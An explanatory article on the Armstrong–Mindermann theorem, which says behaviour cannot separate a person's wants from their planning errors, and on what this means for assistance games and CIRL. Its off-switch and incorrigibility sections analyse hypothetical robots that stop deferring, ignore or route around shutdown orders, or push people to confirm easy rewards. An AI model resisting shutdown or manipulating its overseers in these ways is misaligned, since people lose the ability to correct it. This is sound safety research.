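# What the Armstrong–Mindermann impossibility means for assistance games and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

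## Assistance games and the theorem about planners and rewards

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that works for a person without knowing at the start what that person wants. The machine learns this largely by watching what the person does. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the model under the name in its title, often shortened to CIRL. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the paper, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, and the assistance game is now the formal core of CHAI's approach to AI safety.

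Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a theorem that matters for any machine that infers what people want from their behaviour. Behaviour depends both on what people want and on how well they pursue it. The theorem shows that behaviour alone does not reveal how much each contributes, and that a preference for simple explanations, the usual remedy in such cases, does not solve the problem either.

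### Russell's three principles

Most AI systems follow what Russell calls the standard model, in which people specify an objective and the machine pursues it. Russell argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that this model fails outside the laboratory because people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly. A capable machine with a fixed and slightly wrong objective has reason to gather resources and resist anyone who interferes. For example, software that selects social media posts to maximize clicks can get more of them by making users more predictable.

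Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) puts three principles in the place of the standard model. In paraphrase:

1. The machine has one objective, which is to satisfy human preferences as fully as it can.
2. At the start it does not know for certain what those preferences are.
3. What it can find out about them comes, in the end, from human behaviour.

"Behaviour" is a broad term here. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) counts choices, commands, requests, permissions and even inaction as evidence, along with the things people make and the institutions they live under. Telling a robot what you want is therefore also behaviour that the robot has to interpret.

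### The game

A CIRL game has two players, a human and a robot, and the following parts:

- S, the set of states the world can be in.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the human and to the robot.
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the two players act in state s.
- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters. One of them, θ, describes what this particular human wants.
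- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward function, which turns a state, a pair of actions and θ into a number.
- P₀(s₀, θ), the probability distribution from which the starting state and θ come.
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

The human sees θ and the robot does not. At each step both players observe the state, act, see what the other did and receive the same reward. The parameter can encode any sort of goal. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), a later Berkeley paper co-authored by Russell, gives the example of a programming task in which θ is the set of tests the finished code should pass.

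The original name refers to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an older technique that infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two faults in using it on its own. First, a robot that watched its owner every morning and adopted the owner's reward function would end up trying to get coffee for itself. This is easily fixed by having the robot maximise the human's reward and treat the observations as evidence about what that reward is. The second, deeper fault is that ordinary IRL assumes the person acts efficiently, as though no robot were there, which leaves out teaching. Making coffee quickly, for example, does little to show a robot where the spare beans are. Because both players in a CIRL game collect the same reward, the human gains by giving up a little reward now to inform the robot, and the robot gains by asking.

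"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" also proves that the robot can play optimally while tracking only the current state and its belief about θ. That belief contains everything the robot has learned from the human.

### How the robot learns, and what it has to assume

The belief is a probability distribution over Θ. Each time the human takes an action a in state s, the robot revises the belief by Bayes' rule:

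P(θ | s, a) ∝ P(a | s, θ) · P(θ)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". P(θ) is the robot's belief before the action. P(a | s, θ) is the robot's human model, the probability that a human who wants θ would do a in state s. The parts listed above don't include this model. In theory, one can compute the best pair of policies (a policy specifies what a player does in every situation) and assume that the human follows their half. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that nobody can program real people to do so. Laidlaw and colleagues say that two difficulties have kept assistance games small: the need for an accurate human model and the amount of computation required to make good decisions under uncertainty. The need for a model is not specific to CIRL. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that every IRL method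 must assume some relation between what an agent wants and what it does.

The usual choice is Boltzmann rationality:

P(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a; θ))

Q(s, a; θ) is the total reward, as measured by θ, that the person can expect after taking action a in state s. The number β sets how reliably the person picks good actions. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely whatever the person wants, so the robot learns nothing from watching. As β grows, the person becomes more likely to choose a best action, and in the limit always does.

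Suppose a robot thinks a person is equally likely to want coffee or tea, and that the right machine is worth 1 to the person and the wrong one 0. The person walks to the coffee machine. If the robot assumes the person's rationality is β = 2, its belief that they want coffee rises from 50% to 88%. With β = 10 it rises above 99.9%, and with β = 0 it stays at 50%. A higher β does not always help, though, because a robot that expects perfect behavior cannot distinguish between goals that share the same best route. In a simulated navigation task, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot did best when it assumed an intermediate level of rationality.

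There are respectable reasons to use the formula. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives it from the principle of maximum entropy. Of all models of a person whose choices fall short of the best by a given expected amount, it adds the fewest further assumptions. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, derives it from axioms about how an agent should choose. One axiom, from the psychologist Duncan Luce in 1959, requires that the odds between two options not depend on which other options are available. Pitis notes that this fails when some options are near-copies of others. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), the formula also remains the standard model in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which tunes chatbots on people's comparisons between answers.

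The formula cannot represent a person who goes wrong in the same direction every time. It treats people's errors as random, and the more reward an error loses, the rarer it is. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes this its main criticism and calls for richer models of human limits. Russell agrees that something richer is necessary. He observes that when a chess player loses, the player has made a mistake somewhere, and a machine that assumed perfect play might conclude that the player wanted to lose. The machine therefore has to take account of how people actually think.

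### The theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether a machine could learn how people think from the same behaviour it uses to learn what they want. They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives each state and action a number between −1 and 1, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and blunders. A planner–reward pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's policy π when p(R) = π. The losing chess player fits at least two pairs, a poor planner with a reward for winning and an excellent planner with a reward for losing.

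They then give the machine every advantage. It already knows the whole policy, meaning what the person would do in every state, so further observation has nothing to add. Even so:

*For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.*

The proof uses a planner p that outputs π for every reward function R, so p(R) = π. Observing behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward function. It rules out only the planners that don't produce π for any reward function.

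IRL researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. For example, doubling every reward does not change which actions are best. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that when the planner is known and has the Boltzmann form, behaviour determines the reward function up to a "potential", a set of bonuses and penalties attached to states that leaves the policy unchanged. Watching the same person in enough different environments can narrow such ambiguities further, but not the ambiguity between planner and reward, because the planner that ignores its input can be written for any set of environments.

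Armstrong and Mindermann measure how much harm ignorance of the planner can do in terms of regret, the reward an agent loses by following its policy instead of the best one. They use a result from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studied agents that see only a distorted version of their true reward. For any policy the agent adopts, some reward function gives it at least half of the greatest possible regret. A machine that assumes nothing about the planner cannot rule out that reward function.

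This part of the work is not deep. A reviewer for NeurIPS 2018, which published the paper, found little in it beyond the earlier result and advised shifting the emphasis to simplicity. Impossibility results of this type usually depend on treating all hypotheses alike, whereas scientists prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the data equally well.

### Why simplicity does not help

To make "simpler" exact, Armstrong and Mindermann use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. A simplicity prior gives more probability to planner–reward pairs with shorter programs. The trouble is that some very short programs produce useless pairs. The paper calls these pairs degenerate and describes three:

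- The indifferent planner with zero reward, (p_π, 0). The person wants nothing and simply behaves as they do.
- The greedy planner with a reward for whatever the person does, (p_g, R_π). The reward R_π is 1 for the action the person in fact takes in each state and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Every habit and every slip becomes a goal, achieved perfectly.
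- The double negative of the greedy pair, (−p_g, −R_π). The person dislikes each thing they do and always picks the action they like least.

All three pairs predict the person's behaviour without error, and all three are also simple. The shortest program that outputs a compatible pair can be extended to output any of them. Running that pair's planner on its reward function gives the policy π. A few more lines of code turn π into the indifferent planner or the reward R_π, and a few more attach the zero reward or the greedy planner. If these steps never add more than c bits to a program, then each degenerate pair is at most c bits more complex than the simplest compatible pair, and therefore at most c bits more complex than any compatible explanation of the person's behaviour, however insightful.

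A similar argument shows that simplicity does little to determine the sign of the reward. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that flips the sign of the reward function it receives and then does what p would do. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R. Someone who pursues R with ordinary human competence therefore behaves identically to someone who pursues −R with equally thorough incompetence, and adding two minus signs to the program for one gives the program for the other. So even if a machine found the right pair (p, R), simplicity would give it little reason to prefer that pair to (−p, −R), and a machine that acted on −R would consistently work against the person.

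The prior still fails if it penalizes running time as well as program length. The indifferent pair runs about as fast as the policy itself. The two greedy pairs also keep a low penalty, provided that planners can take the code of a reward function as input and not just its values. Requiring only the reward function or only the planner to be simple doesn't help either, because the zero reward function is as simple as possible and the greedy planner is nearly so.

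### What is proved and what is argued

These results hold relative to a "reasonable" programming language, one in which the conversions are short. This condition is necessary because someone could design a language with the answer built in, where the single character 0 stands for a particular person's true planner and reward and all other pairs take enormous programs. In that language, the simplest pair would be the true one. Ordinary languages seem to meet the condition, but Armstrong and Mindermann give no figure for c and ask only that it be "intuitively low enough". A NeurIPS reviewer of an earlier draft complained that the corresponding constant might be large. The size matters because, under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so a gap of 10 bits means odds of about a thousand to one and a gap of 30 bits about a billion to one. The minus signs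 should add very few bits. Wrapping a policy into a reward function adds somewhat more, and nobody has measured how many for a realistic human policy.

The proofs do not establish how complex the sensible pair is, the one that people would recognise as a fair account of someone's wants and failings. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that its complexity is well above the minimum, so that a simplicity prior would favour the degenerate pairs over it. They call their case for this mostly qualitative.

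Part of the case is that a sensible pair must contain a lot of detail about human error. For example, it must imply that people suffer from anchoring, the bias by which an irrelevant number, such as the end of their social security number, shifts what they will pay. It must also imply how strong the effect is and why it is stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs imply nothing this detailed. The paper adds that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, between people and even with the order of questions, which suggests that the policy does not determine every choice in a sensible pair. Philosophers and economists have also long looked for a simple recipe without finding one.

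These arguments are inconclusive because human behaviour is complicated too, so the sensible pair may be no more complicated than the alternatives. If the shortest program for a person's behaviour worked by representing their wants and then pursuing them imperfectly, the sensible pair would be among the simplest, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer programs built on top of it. The long search for a recipe is weak evidence against that possibility, since nobody has had a complete human policy to search with. If the conjecture is false, simplicity may favour the sensible pair over the degenerate pairs more than the paper suggests. The reversed pair would still be close to the sensible pair in complexity, because that result does not depend on the conjecture.

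The theorem also covers only policies, not the reasoning that produces them. The paper's example is a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet. She may want the money and have worked out the odds from the cards. Or she may want to please her opponent Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that he holds the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites in that situation, but both lead her to call. Someone who could read the procedure in Alice's head might be able to tell which reward she has, but only after deciding which parts of the procedure represent the cards, Bob and winning.

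People do work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as a mistake, and that these assumptions don't come from observation. They call them normative assumptions and hold that a learning machine needs some too. The sign of β in the Boltzmann formula is one. If β is changed from 2 to −2, the formula describes a person who tends to choose the worse option, and the robot that sees its owner walk to the coffee machine then assigns 88% probability to the owner wanting tea.

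## What the theorem implies inside an assistance game

The theorem describes a machine that assumes nothing about how a person's wants turn into actions. A robot in an assistance game starts with a model of the human, so the theorem doesn't stop it from learning. But what it learns depends on that model, which it cannot fully check by observing the human's behaviour.

### Where the planner enters

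In CIRL, a policy for the human maps θ and the history of the game to an action. As a function of θ, it is a planner in the theorem's sense. To find the best pair of policies, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a coordinator who sees everything both players see, but not θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the human a rule for turning θ into an action and tells the robot what to do. The robot also knows the human's rule, so it can interpret the action that follows. The resulting policies are the best the two players could achieve by coordinating perfectly before the human learns θ.

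The same paper describes an apprenticeship version of the game. In a learning phase the robot sees the human act, and in a deployment phase the robot acts alone. The usual assumption, as in ordinary IRL, is that the human acts efficiently and doesn't teach, which the paper calls "demonstration by expert". IRL is the robot's best response to such a human.

In both versions the robot is uncertain about θ but certain about the planner. The definition of the game also allows a designer to make the robot uncertain about the planner, by letting θ describe a person's biases as well as their wants. But the robot would then face the ambiguity in the theorem. A small example from the CIRL paper shows how.

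### Paperclips and staples

A human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot starts with a uniform prior over θ between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

Suppose the human makes two staples when θ is below 1/3, two paperclips when it is above 2/3, and one of each in between. If the robot sees two staples, it infers that θ lies between 0 and 1/3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that it should act as though θ were the average of that range, 1/6. Ninety staples are worth 90 × 5/6 = 75 on that estimate, while the mixed batch is worth 50 whatever θ is.

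The paper stops there, but the example is easy to extend. Add a second possible human, the reversed human, who acts on θ as the first would act on 1 − θ and so makes staples when they want paperclips. Let w be the probability that the robot gives at the start to the first, straightforward human. After two staples, the robot's options have these expected values:

| The robot makes | Straightforward human | Reversed human | Overall |
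|---|---|---|---|
| 90 staples | 75 | 15 | 15 + 60w |
| 50 of each | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 90 paperclips | 15 | 75 | 75 − 60w |

Ninety staples beat the mixed batch only if w is above 7/12, or about 58%, and ninety paperclips beat it only if w is below 5/12. Between those values the robot makes the mixed batch, as it would have done without watching the human, so watching adds no expected value. If the robot fully trusts the human, watching raises the expected value of its work from 50 to about 67.

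Further observation doesn't help, even if the human makes supplies every day for years. Both humans are equally likely to make two staples, two paperclips or one of each, so Bayes' rule leaves w unchanged. Armstrong and Mindermann make the general point that the probability of a policy given a reward function is undefined without a prior over planners.

An uneven prior on θ would break the tie. Suppose w is 1/2 and the robot believes that θ has a 1/2 chance of being in the bottom third of its range, a 1/3 chance of being in the middle third and a 1/6 chance of being in the top third, with all values within a third equally likely. A person who makes two staples is then three times as likely to be straightforward as reversed, so w rises to 3/4 and 90 staples have an expected value of 60. But a person who makes two paperclips is three times as likely to be reversed, so the robot overrules their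 apparent preference and makes 90 staples for them too.

The robot can't learn this prior by watching more people, either. If half of a population makes staples and a sixth makes paperclips, staples could be popular among people who act on their preferences, or paperclips could be popular among people who act against them. The prior on θ is therefore a normative assumption, just as w is.

### Questions, lessons and codes

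One might reply that a robot in an assistance game can ask the human questions as well as watch, and that the human has a reason to teach it.

Teaching the robot can increase the total reward in the game. Suppose θ is 0.49, so that two staples are worth 1.02 to the human and one of each is worth 1. An expert demonstrator makes two staples, and the robot follows with 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human gives up 0.02 and makes one of each instead, the robot makes the mixed batch, worth 50. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that in the best pair of policies, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, whereas the expert demonstrator does so only when θ is exactly 1/2.

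This works because the robot knows how to interpret the lesson. The theorem covers lessons and answers too, because the policy it assumes is known includes what the person would say in reply to any question, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that a state can contain a conversation's whole history. A reversed human who wants paperclips will say "staples" when asked, and w will stay the same. Questions can help the robot learn the policy much faster, which matters a great deal in practice, but they can't give it information that the policy doesn't contain.

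The robot's assumptions about teaching can even determine whether the human can correct it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a human and a robot build one of two shapes from blocks. Two blocks are in place, and each player will add one more. The first shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the human wants the first shape, but the robot initially gives it a probability of only 20%.

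If the robot assumes the human is an expert who isn't teaching, a block at the side is weak evidence for the first shape, because someone who wanted the second shape might also have put it there. Its probability rises only to 33%, and the robot puts its own block on top. If the human puts a block on top instead, the robot completes the second shape by adding one at the side. The human gets the wrong shape either way, even if the robot assumes the human is more rational.

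A robot that assumes the human is teaching it takes a block at the side to mean the first shape and a block on top to mean the second, so it is certain of the goal after one move. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this kind of reasoning gives the best possible result in any game where each goal has its own signal and the human loses nothing by signalling. They argue that it gives people more control even when the robot's model of the human is inaccurate. In the example, though, a person who wants the second shape and isn't teaching might place a block at the side because either move suits them, and the robot would then build the first shape. A person who used the two signals the other way round would get the wrong shape every time.

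A code that both players agree on before the game does help, because it fixes the planner. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, 2026) uses such a code in a game where a human and an assistant play many rounds while θ changes. The code is a shared table that translates strings of human actions into policies for the assistant. When the assistant should change its policy, the human plays the string for the new one. The paper's algorithms guarantee that the pair's average reward approaches at least 63% of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false. When the number of rounds grows a hundredfold, the bound on the average shortfall from that 63% level drops about tenfold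 with the code and about threefold without it.

These guarantees don't conflict with the theorem, because the assistant sees its reward after every round. A reversed human would cause it little trouble, since it could respond to two staples with 90 staples, see a low reward, and try paperclips the next time. A robot that helps real people can't directly observe how well it has served them, and only gets more of their behaviour to interpret. The guarantees also require the human to follow a prescribed algorithm. Agreeing on a code doesn't prove that a person will keep to it, since a reversed human would use the code backwards.

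### When a robot should defer

The main safety argument for assistance games is that a robot unsure of what people want has a reason to let them switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a simple model of this argument. The robot is considering an action but doesn't know U, the action's value to the human. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

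With a rational human, who allows the action exactly when U is at least 0, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be positive or negative. Suppose U is equally likely to be 40 or −20. On average, acting at once is worth 10 and waiting is worth 20, because the human blocks the action when U is −20.

If the human makes the right decision only with probability p, waiting is worth 30p − 10, which is better than acting at once only when p is above 2/3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general condition for the case where the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The robot's incentive to wait is

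Δ = σ² · E[slope] − |μ| · P(correction)

The slope is the rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow the action as U increases. P(correction) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Greater uncertainty about U strengthens the incentive to wait only if the average slope is positive. If it is negative, the robot should never wait. The paper's example of a human who shouldn't have the switch is a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car.

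The slope is a property of the planner, so the theorem applies to it. Suppose the robot in the numerical example gives equal probability to a straightforward human and to a reversed one who blocks good actions and allows bad ones. Waiting is then worth 5, less than the 10 from acting at once, so the robot acts without asking, even though it is just as uncertain about U as before. A robot that has reason to defer to people because it is uncertain what they want can therefore lose that reason if it is also uncertain how their choices reflect what they want.

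*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) uses a model in which chance decides at the start whether the human is rational, and an irrational human picks the worse option. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, call this picture of irrationality unrealistic. They model people as rational within the limits of their abilities and prove that a robot will remain under such a person's supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what the person wants. Their objection is reasonable, and a designer should give a very low probability to a human who systematically picks the worse option, but assigning that probability is a normative assumption.

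### Robots with the wrong model

Designers can also get the model wrong. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a robot that chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. There is a 10% chance that a programming error has turned the minus sign into a plus. A robot with the error always expects the risky action to be worth at least 2, so it takes that action whatever the human tells it. In the 5% of cases where the robot is faulty and θ is 1, the human loses 50. This contributes an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the human can gain on average from all other cases combined.

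Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects to do better by ignoring it. If the designers hard-code the robot to obey the switch, the human can recommend the safe action and then order a shutdown if the robot ignores the recommendation. This strategy earns 0.9 on average. But the faulty robot will take a route on which it never receives the shutdown order, if there is one. Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should be a small, separately verified module that works even when the rest of the system contains serious errors.

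The error in this example is in the robot's reward function, not its model of the human. But the earlier guarantees require the robot's belief about θ to be correct given the evidence, and Carey traces the failure to a violation of this condition. A wrong human model violates it too. One proposed safeguard is for the robot to obey orders for a trial period, check how well its model predicts them, and defer permanently if the predictions are poor. Carey shows that this can fail when the robot confuses two different actions. It also fails to resolve the ambiguity in the theorem, because the straightforward and reversed models predict a person's orders equally well.

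A separate problem, called fully updated deference, can arise without any error. Once a robot has learned everything it can about what people want, it may have no uncertainty left and so no reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a version of this, in which a robot that is certain of U should wait only if the human is perfectly rational. Little is lost if the robot has learned the right thing, but if it became certain through a wrong model of the human, it will treat the person's objections as mistakes. The theorem's ambiguity is different because it can remain after the robot has nothing more to learn from behaviour.

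Armstrong raised a related objection to CIRL early on, in an informal exchange with fellow AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The game specifies almost nothing about the human except that they know the reward function. Armstrong argued that a robot that could influence people, and assumed they were perfectly rational, might exploit this by pushing them to confirm whichever reward was easiest to maximize.

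Christiano replied that a Bayesian robot would have no reason to do this if its model treats people's preferences as fixed before it acts. Such a robot can't expect to move its beliefs in a direction it chooses. In the original paperclip example, its estimate of θ starts at 1/2, and the three estimates it might reach after watching are 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, which also average 1/2. If it knows that it forced an answer out of someone, it won't treat that answer as evidence. Armstrong answered that a robot committed to perfect rationality would have to take even forced behaviour at face value. If people were forced to take heroin and then asked for more, the robot would conclude that people like heroin when someone forces it on them.

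Christiano seems to be right about the usual Bayesian design. Armstrong's robot appears to need one model for predicting people and a second, inconsistent model for interpreting them. But Christiano's reply doesn't provide a good model of the human, and he agreed that specifying how behaviour depends on preferences is very difficult.

### Which errors are harmless

A human model doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) identifies exactly which errors are harmless. Suppose a robot with unlimited data assumes the person's planner is f when it is really g. The robot will settle on some reward function that would lead f to produce the behaviour it sees. The error is harmless if this reward function is always equivalent to the true one. Under a strict definition, two reward functions are equivalent if they rank all possible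 policies in the same order.

Skalse and Abate prove that, as long as the person never does anything the robot's model rules out, an error is harmless only when

g(R) = f(t(R)) for every reward function R,

where t is a change that always leaves the reward function equivalent to the original. In other words, the real person must behave exactly as the assumed person would if their rewards were altered in some way that makes no difference. For the ranking of policies, three kinds of change qualify, alone or in combination: multiplying all rewards by a positive number, adding a potential, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average.

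Misjudging how reliable a person is can therefore be harmless. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 10 behaves exactly like one with β = 2 whose rewards are all five times as large. If a robot assumes β = 2 for this person, it will infer the true rewards multiplied by five, which gives the same ranking of policies, provided it has plenty of data and its set of possible rewards includes the larger ones. With a single observation and two fixed goals, as in the coffee and tea example, the assumed β still affects how confident the robot becomes.

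The reversed human fails the test, because exchanging θ and 1 − θ can turn the robot's best option into its worst.

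## Experiments with assumed, learned and imitated human models

A robot can't get its human model from behaviour alone, so its designers have to add assumptions or information. They can write down a model, have the robot learn one under additional assumptions, or train one to imitate people whose goals they already know.

In the navigation task mentioned earlier, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the robot an explicitly specified model of the human, and the robot did best when it assumed an intermediate level of rationality. Even that model was not strictly true, because it assumed a noisy expert who wasn't teaching, whereas the simulated human chose a route that would teach the robot where the rewards were.

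### Learning the planner

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, ask how little a robot needs to assume to get round the impossibility theorem. Their example is a graduate student who begins a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner. But the same behaviour fits a student who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later, and a robot that treats errors as random can't tell which explanation is right.

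The researchers first assume that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This excludes planners that change arbitrarily from one task to the next, but not a person who consistently pursues the opposite of what they want. The researchers therefore also assume either that the robot knows the person's reward function in some tasks or that the person is close to optimal. Either of these further assumptions is normative in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

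The experiments use randomly generated mazes of 14 × 14 squares, seven of which carry a reward or penalty. A demonstrator can stay put or move in one of four directions, and sometimes slips sideways. There are twelve simulated demonstrators, made up of six planners that each come with and without Boltzmann noise:

- An optimal planner.
- A naive planner that overvalues immediate rewards and doesn't foresee its own temptation.
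- A sophisticated planner with the same weakness that takes detours to avoid temptation.
- A myopic planner that looks only a few steps ahead.
- An overconfident planner that underestimates the risk of slipping.
- An underconfident planner that overestimates it.

The robot models the planner as a neural network that takes a maze and a reward function and produces a policy. Training can adjust the network until its policies match the demonstrator's. To infer what the demonstrator wants, training can instead hold the network fixed and adjust the reward function.

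Each method receives 8,000 demonstrations. One method learns the planner from 7,000 mazes with known rewards, then infers the rewards in the other 1,000. Another, which assumes near-optimality, first trains the network to copy a simulated optimal agent, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations. The comparison methods use networks trained to copy an optimal or a Boltzmann-rational agent and then left fixed.

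The score is the true reward an optimal planner would collect by pursuing the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum. The last two columns below show averages of the published scores, first for demonstrators without Boltzmann noise and then for those with it.

| Human model | All demonstrators | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | 67.0% | 87% | 47% |
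| Assumed Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% | 75% | 85% |
| Learned, with some rewards known | 89.5% | 87% | 92% |
| Learned, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% | 87% | 86% |
| Learned, with no such start | 2.6% | 3% | 3% |

Learning the planner beats both fixed assumptions on average, but much of the gain comes from adapting to noise. The robot that starts from an optimal planner does about as well as whichever fixed assumption suits the demonstrator. Learning a systematic bias helps most clearly with the noisy versions of the naive and sophisticated planners, where the score is almost 99% with known rewards, compared with about 76% under the Boltzmann assumption.

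### Good predictions and useless rewards

The method in the last row of the table learns the planner and the rewards together from a random start. Shah and colleagues also measured how well each method predicted a demonstrator's actions after moving the walls of the maze but leaving the rewards in place. For the optimal demonstrator, the random-start method predicted 72.4% of actions correctly, against 63.6% for the method with an optimal start. It was the best predictor for all twelve demonstrators, even though the rewards it inferred were almost useless.

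The theorem shows only that useless planner–reward pairs exist and that some of them are simple. In this experiment, ordinary training found one without anyone constructing it. The training included a small penalty on large network weights, which is a rough preference for simple planners, but this didn't prevent the failure. The failure may have occurred because the network developed its own encoding of the rewards, which made sense only in combination with the planner it had learned.

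A human model can also predict actions poorly and still recover most of the reward. The researchers replaced the neural network with an exact planning calculation that assumes a near-optimal demonstrator. For the optimal demonstrator, this recovered 98.1% of the reward but predicted only 25.7% of the actions, partly because several actions are often equally good. A designer who chose between these human models by how well they predicted behaviour would have picked the one that recovered less of the reward.

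Comparison with the exact calculation also shows how much reward is lost by using neural networks. On the same demonstrator, the methods that learned a planner using either assumption recovered between 86% and 89% of the reward. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning people's biases, and recommend a middle ground between learning from data and building in known biases. The exact calculation is fragile, however, and recovered only 8.7% of the reward from the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. Better networks might reduce the loss, but they would still need one of the two assumptions.

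All of these people were simulated, so the researchers could give the robot some of the true rewards. With real people, someone would first have to decide what the person wanted in those tasks.

### Irrationality as a source of information

The loss from neural planners makes it hard to see how much a correct model of human bias would help. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) remove this problem by giving the robot the exact model. They start with the standard calculation of a state's value, the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, and change one part at a time to produce eight kinds of irrational human. These include people who overestimate their control over events, people who are too optimistic and people who plan only a few steps ahead.

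In small random problems with 64 possible reward functions, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality, at a suitable strength, gave the robot more information about the reward than perfect rationality did. The exception was a bias modelled on loss aversion.

In one driving simulation, a short-sighted driver drives worse than a far-sighted one but reveals more about their reward function. The driver has to merge into traffic, and the robot considers four possible reward functions, which differ in how much the driver cares about speed and other things. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the same two cars in every case. One who plans only three or five steps ahead also merges there, unless they care a great deal about speed, in which case they leave the road to overtake. After watching the driver who plans three steps ahead, the robot's belief is about as good as giving the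 true reward function a probability of 50%. The figure for the driver who plans seven steps ahead is 25%, the same as a blind guess.

These gains depend on having the right model. When the robot treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational, it often did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby reward because a larger one lies beyond their planning horizon. A robot using the Boltzmann model infers that the distant reward isn't much larger. A roughly correct model was often enough, though. A robot that knew the type of bias but misjudged its strength usually did better than one using the Boltzmann model, and so did a robot that mistook one form of short-sightedness for another.

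Chan and colleagues say they didn't use real people because they would need to know people's true reward functions to score the robot's inferences. They would have to infer these from behaviour or from what people said, using the same kind of assumptions they wanted to test. The ambiguity the theorem describes is therefore a problem for the experimenter as well as the robot.

### How close a model has to be

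Skalse and Abate's condition, described earlier, identifies which errors in a human model are harmless. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study how the harm grows with the size of the error. They measure the error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model gives every action the same probability as the real person does and grows as the two sets of probabilities move further apart.

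The paper's first result applies to any task with continuous actions, any human model and any set of demonstrations. In every such case there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close to the model as you like, in every state and for every reward function, but for whom the squared error in the robot's inferred reward parameters is more than half the largest possible. The proof adjusts the person's probabilities only around the exact actions that the robot observed, and the paper argues that real people are unlikely to differ from a model in this way.

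The second result gives conditions under which small errors stay small:

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · D

Here θ̃ is the inferred reward parameter, θ* is the true one, and D is the average divergence between the person and the model in the states the person visits. Halving D halves the upper bound on the expected squared error. The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity, which both the person and the model must satisfy. Roughly, it means that if an action becomes less attractive as a reward grows, it can't become more attractive again as the reward grows further. For example, improving the chocolate won't make someone who prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. The biases simulated in the paper mostly satisfy the condition, but the paper also gives a simple navigation problem that violates it.

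Hong and colleagues then tested the idea on data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate them and had the robot infer the pad's position from that policy's behaviour. The robot initially modelled the player as a near-perfect pilot. As the researchers mixed more of the imitation policy into this model, the robot's estimate of the position improved, with no sign that a small modelling error caused a large mistake.

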